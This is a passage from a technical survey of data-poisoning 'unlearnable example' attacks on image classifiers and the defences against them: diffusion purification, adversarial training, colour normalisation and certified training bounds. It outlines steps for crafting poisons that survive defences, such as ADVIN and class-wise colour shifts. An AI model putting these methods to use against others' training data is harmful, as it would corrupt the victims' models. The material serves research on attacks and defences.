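| Autoregressive | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

Learning the distortions helped slightly against the attack they were learned from, but made results much worse against three of the others. When Dang and colleagues learned new distortions from data poisoned by the tangent-kernel attack, accuracy on that attack rose to 85.88%. The older UEraser still beat the learned distortions on all six attacks tested. For the sixth, the error-maximizing attack, the published figures for both learned and random distortions are identical to those for the error-minimizing attack, possibly because of a copying error.

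These UEraser results are far better than those Wang, Zhang and colleagues report for the same method, such as 45.83% on autoregressive noise. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained for 80. A defence that looks weak may only need longer training, though that takes more compute.

Zhu, Yu and Gao combine strong augmentation with perturbations of their own. They adversarially train a two-layer network on the suspect data, then perturb the data to raise that network's loss, so that simple patterns no longer predict the labels. Computing the perturbations on this small network is more than three times as fast as on a ResNet-18. The combined method gave 88.01% accuracy on error-minimizing data and 89.00% on tangent-kernel data, but 61.19% on error-maximizing data.

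### Repainting the images with a generative model

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To purify a perturbed image, the victim adds noise to it and uses a trained diffusion model to remove the noise. The model fills in detail like that in its own training images, which replaces much of the perturbation.

The protection comes from redrawing the fine detail, because the noise alone would not be enough. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for each pixel value, about three times the usual budget, a known pattern of 8/255 across a CIFAR image would still stand out by about 17 standard deviations. Broad changes in colour can survive the redrawing because they resemble the variation in colour among natural pictures. An extreme pixel can survive because it is much larger than the noise.

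Purification also damages clean images. In Yu, Zheng and colleagues' tests with 60% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, a network trained without any defence reached an average accuracy of 91.78% over five attacks. Purifying every image lowered this to 85.64%, while purifying only the images their filter flagged gave 92.17%. With 80% perturbed, the three figures were 87.47%, 85.91% and 90.61%. When a dataset mixes clean and perturbed images, training without a defence is therefore worth trying before purifying everything.

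Wang, Ni and colleagues note that generative methods restore images well but depend on complex models and extra data, which makes them hard to use at large scale. The extra data also affect how to read the results, because if the diffusion model learned from clean images of the same kind, the victim already has access to much of what the perturbations were supposed to withhold.

### Perturbations built to survive

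Attackers' first responses targeted adversarial training. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) argue in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* that poisons crafted with ordinary models rely on fragile features, which adversarial training teaches the victim model to ignore. Their method, ADVIN, uses features that survive small adversarial perturbations.

1. Push every image of a class toward the same wrong class, using PGD on the crafting model.
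2. Adversarially train the crafting model to give the perturbed images their wrong labels.
3. Repeat until the crafting model assigns 99% of the perturbed images to the intended wrong class, then release them with their true labels.

The victim model was a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at 8/255. ADVIN lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 85.14% to 56.52%, and its accuracy under a PGD attack from 51.71% to 0.57%. Error-maximizing perturbations of the same size lowered clean accuracy only to 78.83%. On SVHN, however, error-minimizing noise did more damage than ADVIN, lowering accuracy to 58.54% compared with 63.88%.

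ADVIN's perturbations had a budget of 32/255, four times both the usual budget and the victim's. Theorem 1 requires the victim's budget to match that of the perturbations, so ADVIN doesn't contradict it. Changes of that size are also hard to call invisible, since people in the bird survey spotted most photographs with perturbations a quarter of that size or less.

Robust unlearnable examples, from Fu, He and colleagues (2022), stay within 8/255. They extend error-minimizing noise by choosing each perturbation δ to keep the loss low even after adversarial training adds its own perturbation δ′:

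$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon'}\;L\big(f(x+\delta+\delta'),y\big).$$

Here ε′ is the training budget the poisoner expects, which is smaller than ε. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test, these perturbations left the adversarially trained VGG-19 at 51.09%, about 34 points below its accuracy on clean data. But JPEG compression, which the method was not designed to resist, brings accuracy back to 80.99%. Zhu, Yu and Gao explain theoretically why such attacks can exist. If changes of size ε can make a dataset linearly separable, then changes of size ε + ε′ can keep it separable under adversarial training with a budget of ε′. The poisoner uses the extra ε′ to cancel the effect of the training.

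The dual-branch method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues is meant to survive many defences at once. It combines two changes to each image. The first is a class-targeted perturbation within 8/255, computed on five snapshots of a crafting model. The second adds a constant to each colour channel, with different constants for each class. Compression and purification preserve this colour shift. Grayscale conversion weakens it but leaves much of the first perturbation intact. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data averaged 23.29% accuracy across seven defences and no defence, compared with 39.58% for the next most resistant attack.

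Wang, Zhang and colleagues restrict the colour shift with measures of visual similarity instead of the 8/255 limit, so the comparison with the other attacks isn't on equal terms. The shift also accounts for most of the added resistance. The fine pattern alone, computed on one model, left accuracy at 80.66% after JPEG compression.

A victim who suspects a colour shift can subtract each image's average red, green and blue values. This cancels any constant added to a colour channel, except where values were clipped at black or white. Combining this kind of normalization with JPEG compression raised accuracy to 67.97%, the best result against the dual-branch method in these tests but still far below the roughly 95% that clean data would give.

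Image processing is currently effective against attacks limited to small pixel changes. Of the twelve earlier attacks in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, only class-specific filters kept the trained model's accuracy below 78% after JPEG compression. The attacks that resist better mostly use larger changes, or changes whose size is poorly measured by a pixel norm. Poisoners can also design perturbations to withstand a known defence, as researchers have done for grayscale conversion. But victims can keep trying new defences on the same files after the data is released, when the poisoner can no longer change the perturbations.

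### Guarantees for the trained model

A high test score after one attack doesn't rule out a better attack. Theorem 1 could give a guarantee if the victim knew the true worst-case loss around each perturbed image, but PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which computes an upper bound. One method lets each pixel value range from x − ε to x + ε and computes the range of possible outputs at every layer. If the resulting upper bound on the average loss is small, the average loss on the clean versions of those images must be small too, provided that the poisoner changed no pixel by more than ε.

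*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that computes, at each training update, a set containing all the weights that any permitted change to the data could have produced. The worst performance over the final set is a lower bound on the model's performance under any permitted attack. Certified learnability, by contrast, tries to set an upper bound on the performance a victim can achieve.

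A guaranteed minimum accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy that a real attack leaves. Fowl and colleagues' attack cuts accuracy to 6.25% for a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, when every image can be changed by up to 8/255, so no valid guarantee for that setting can exceed 6.25%. A useful guarantee needs smaller changes, fewer exposed images or a less sensitive training method.

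The enclosed set can also grow much faster than the weights really move. Let $r_t$ be the largest possible distance between the clean and poisoned weights after t updates. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the weights and by at most M per unit of movement in the data, then with learning rate α,

$$r_{t+1}\le(1+\alpha\beta)\,r_t+\alpha M\epsilon.$$

With α = 0.01 and β = 10, any existing gap can grow by 10% at each update, or almost 14,000-fold over 100 updates. A typical CIFAR-10 run takes about 39,000 updates. Tighter calculations slow this growth, but these bounds are easiest to keep useful for small models and short training runs, such as fine-tuning the last layers of a network already trained on trusted data.
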